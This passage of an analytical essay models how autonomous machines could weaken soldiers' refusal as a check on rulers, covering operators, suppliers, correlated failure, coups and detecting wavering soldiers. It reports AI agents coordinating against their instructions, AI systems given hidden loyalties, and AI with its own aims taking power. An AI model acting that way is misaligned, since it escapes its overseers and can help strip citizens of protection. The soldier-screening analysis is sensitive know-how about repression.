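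Political scientists saw early on that machines might end regimes' dependence on human soldiers and police. *Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, argued that the debate over autonomous weapons had focused on war and should also consider how authoritarian regimes might use them at home. Its argument depended on several hypotheticals. Ten years later, machines are much better at finding and killing people, but evidence is still lacking that they can police a city without large numbers of human officers.

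### Operators and technicians can refuse too

If each machine needs its own operator, replacing soldiers with machines mostly changes where people work. In the model, a machine operated by an ordinary recruit is equivalent to a recruit, and the whole force defects after a 10-point shock. The operator might be more willing to obey because he is far from the crowd, in no danger and unable to hear people shouting. But he might also see their faces more clearly through a good camera than through a riot visor, which could make him less willing.

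The number of people needed to operate the machines may fall sharply. Vision of Humanity, which publishes the Global Peace Index, reports a demonstration in which one person controlled more than 200 autonomous drones. Replacing 12 percent of a force of 300,000 would take 36,000 machines. These would need 36,000 operators on duty at a time if each person controlled one machine, but only 180 at the ratio in the demonstration.

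A small group is much easier to select. In the earlier example of a loyalty test, about 0.2 percent of the soldiers it did not flag were wavering. Among 36,000 operators chosen from these men, about 76 would be wavering. Among 180, there would probably be none, although the chance of at least one would be about 32 percent. But each operator who refused would remove 200 machines from the regime's force. A demonstration over open ground is also weak evidence that one person could supervise 200 machines among frightened people in narrow streets.

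People still have to charge the machines, repair them, move them across the city and load any weapons. Like soldiers, they may sympathise with the demonstrators, but they can refuse less conspicuously. A technician who wants to keep the machines in the depot can report a faulty battery. His supervisor might need another technician to check the report, and in a crisis there may not be time.

Companies that supply the software can also object. Duncan reports in *Killer robots are on the horizon* that officials in the Trump administration wanted to use Anthropic's AI model Claude for "any lawful purpose" and called the company a national security risk in the dispute that followed. OpenAI agreed to keep working with the military but said it would not support systems that use force without appropriate human authorisation. The issue led to protests and a few resignations, including that of a leading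 robotics expert at OpenAI.

This check is limited because engineers who resign do not disable the systems they have already delivered, and a government can look for other suppliers or use models that anyone can download. Engineers in an autocracy also risk more by objecting than those in California do. Still, a ruler keeps needing updates and repairs, so his suppliers could again constrain him during a long crisis.

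### How machines fail together

Soldiers have different thresholds for defecting, so even a fast cascade usually reaches some before others. Machines running the same software may all stop at once. Suppose each of 100 machines has a 1 percent chance of failing on the day of an uprising. If the failures are independent, the ruler will probably lose two machines at most. If the machines all depend on the same faulty update, there is a 99 percent chance that he loses none and a 1 percent chance that he loses all 100. He loses one machine on average in both cases, but he could lose the capital only if the machines fail together.

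A fault can also restart a human cascade that the machines had stopped. In the first version of the model, if a violent incident makes 20 of a unit's original 100 members leave, nobody else follows while 12 machines are in place. If the machines then fail and soldiers stop counting them, those 20 are 22.7 percent of the unit's 88 men. This is above the tipping point of 16.7 percent, so all the others leave too.

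Some common failures happen even when the software works. UnHerd, a British magazine, notes that jamming and changing weather can disrupt drones, and that pilots near the front are open to attack. Armies are therefore investing in weapons that select and attack targets without human control. These would depend less on radio links and pilots, but more on software working correctly in situations its designers did not foresee.

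A hacked machine can do a ruler more harm than a broken one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyber-attack on an automated army may give the attacker control of its weapons, not just deprive the owner of them. In the model, suppose 6.7 percent of the force has defected when an attacker turns the machines, which make up 12 percent of it, against the ruler. If soldiers count the machines as defectors, the share jumps to 18.7 percent, and another 10 percent follows in each round until nobody is left. Machines that never defect by themselves can therefore start a cascade among humans if somebody else takes control of them.

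AI agents may also coordinate with one another against their instructions, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found.

Control of the machines can change hands without any technical failure. If they accept orders from whoever holds the right password or office, an interior minister who obtains it during a coup can use them immediately. Human soldiers might wait to see who is winning or refuse to follow him. Their hesitation endangers a ruler who needs to put down a protest, but it also protects him from a usurper in a way that machines carrying out any valid order do not.

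Machines also need a default setting for when no order arrives. In Leipzig in October 1989, commanders withdrew after hearing nothing from Berlin. Machines in their place would have stayed if programmed to hold a street until further notice, but might have let the crowd pass if programmed to wait for authorisation. Whoever chooses the default setting therefore makes part of the decision months before the crisis.

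Using several suppliers can reduce the risk that all the machines fail together. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) compares this with the old practice of dividing armed forces to prevent coups, and warns that division helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control. Suppose a ruler can regain control through a backup command centre, a rival supplier or a physical switch at each depot. If the first two need the national telephone network and the switches need the defence ministry's keys, two people, the network's operator and one ministry official, can together block all three.

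### Soldiers as a check on seizures of power

Automation can also make the person who controls it more dangerous to everyone else. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that until now, people trying to seize power have needed many others to cooperate. A general needs soldiers to occupy ministries, and a president who wants to stay in office illegally needs police to enforce his orders and officials to keep the government running. The attempt fails if enough of them refuse, but a small group may no longer need their cooperation if AI systems can do their work.

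Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways AI could help someone seize power. A head of state could have military and government AI systems built to be loyal to him personally rather than to the law. Developers or intruders could give AI systems loyalties that stay hidden until somebody uses them. A few people at an AI company or in a government could gain exclusive access to systems much more capable than anyone else's and use them to plan a takeover. To make this harder, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, independent experts to check the systems for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share control of military systems.

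*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a broader argument that does not require a coup. Security forces can restrain a government by refusing particular orders, and by overthrowing it or letting others overthrow it if it harms the people they come from. Automation weakens both restraints. A government might become less responsive to its citizens simply because it no longer has to worry about what its police officers' families think.

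The worked model gives a reason to take this seriously before machines can replace whole armies. With evenly spread thresholds, putting machines in 12 percent of the places is enough to stop a 10-point shock from becoming a cascade. When the thresholds follow a bell curve instead, machines add little and are less of a concern, but detection is more of one.

The risk of refusal can restrain a ruler even when most soldiers would obey. One objection is that soldiers are an unreliable check, since most of the police and militiamen deployed in East Germany in October 1989 obeyed, and China's army violently suppressed the protests in Beijing earlier that year. But a ruler who thinks that one company in ten may disobey has a reason not to give an order, even if nearly all the companies would carry it out. This restraint is hard to observe because the order is never given.

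Another objection is that automation replaces soldiers with other people who can refuse, such as operators, technicians and engineers. This is true of machines in late 2026, and it makes a fully automated crackdown unlikely for now. The objection is weaker against Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's longer-term argument, because a few hundred carefully chosen specialists are a much smaller obstacle than tens of thousands of conscripts. The specialists would also be less likely to have relatives in any particular crowd.

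Machines might also refuse illegal orders more consistently than soldiers do. A machine with a rule against attacking peaceful demonstrators would not fear its commander or get angry when people threw stones at it. However, the rule would protect citizens only if the machine could recognise that demonstrators were peaceful and someone could stop the ruler from changing the software.

A participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that people seizing power with AI would have to trust it with the takeover and could not easily use humans to control it at the same time. They might therefore make it easy for AI systems with their own aims to take power instead. This gives a cautious ruler a good reason to keep more humans, but it offers citizens less protection, because rulers who fear losing everything often take large risks and may not believe the warning.

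*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* considers consolidation by existing rulers probably more plausible than a coup, partly because consolidation does not require AI systems to form their own coalition. Soldiers' refusals would matter less in either case. AI increases what the state can do, but it also makes the ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them, so a president could gain power over citizens while losing some to suppliers.

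### Using detection to choose whom to replace

Detection makes a limited number of machines far more useful. In the model with evenly spread thresholds, suppose the ruler replaces a share *m* of the force with machines at random, without trying to identify anyone. After a 10-point shock,

*r* = (1 − *m*)(*r* + 0.1), which gives *r* = 0.1(1 − *m*)/*m*

If machines replace 12 percent of the force at random, 73 percent of the force defects, or about five in six of the remaining humans. When the ruler used detection to choose whom to replace, replacing 12 percent held defections to 6.7 percent. He would have to replace 60 percent at random to get the same result. In this example, identifying the right soldiers therefore limits defections as much as having five times as many machines.

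In the bell-curve company, nearly all the humans defect after a 5-point shock if machines replace 12 soldiers chosen at random. If the security service instead removes 12 of the 20 men with the lowest thresholds and leaves their places empty, defections stop at 1.4 percent. A ruler may have little need for machines if he can reliably identify such men, but otherwise he may have to automate most of his force.

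Most rulers' detection rates probably fall somewhere between these positions, so the two measures are likely to develop together. A ruler could first use machines to replace soldiers at the posts where one refusal would do the most harm, such as armouries, palace gates and communications centres, and then use personnel records to decide which soldiers to move out. The machines could also help him identify more soldiers to remove. For example, a patrol robot with a camera could record which soldiers fired over the crowd's heads and which talked to the demonstrators.

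Soldiers would soon learn what the camera was for. Some would aim more carefully, but others might conclude they were helping train their replacements, and their resentment could add to the shock. In the example with 60 percent detection, a 10-point shock leaves machines only 2 points of margin before every human defects.
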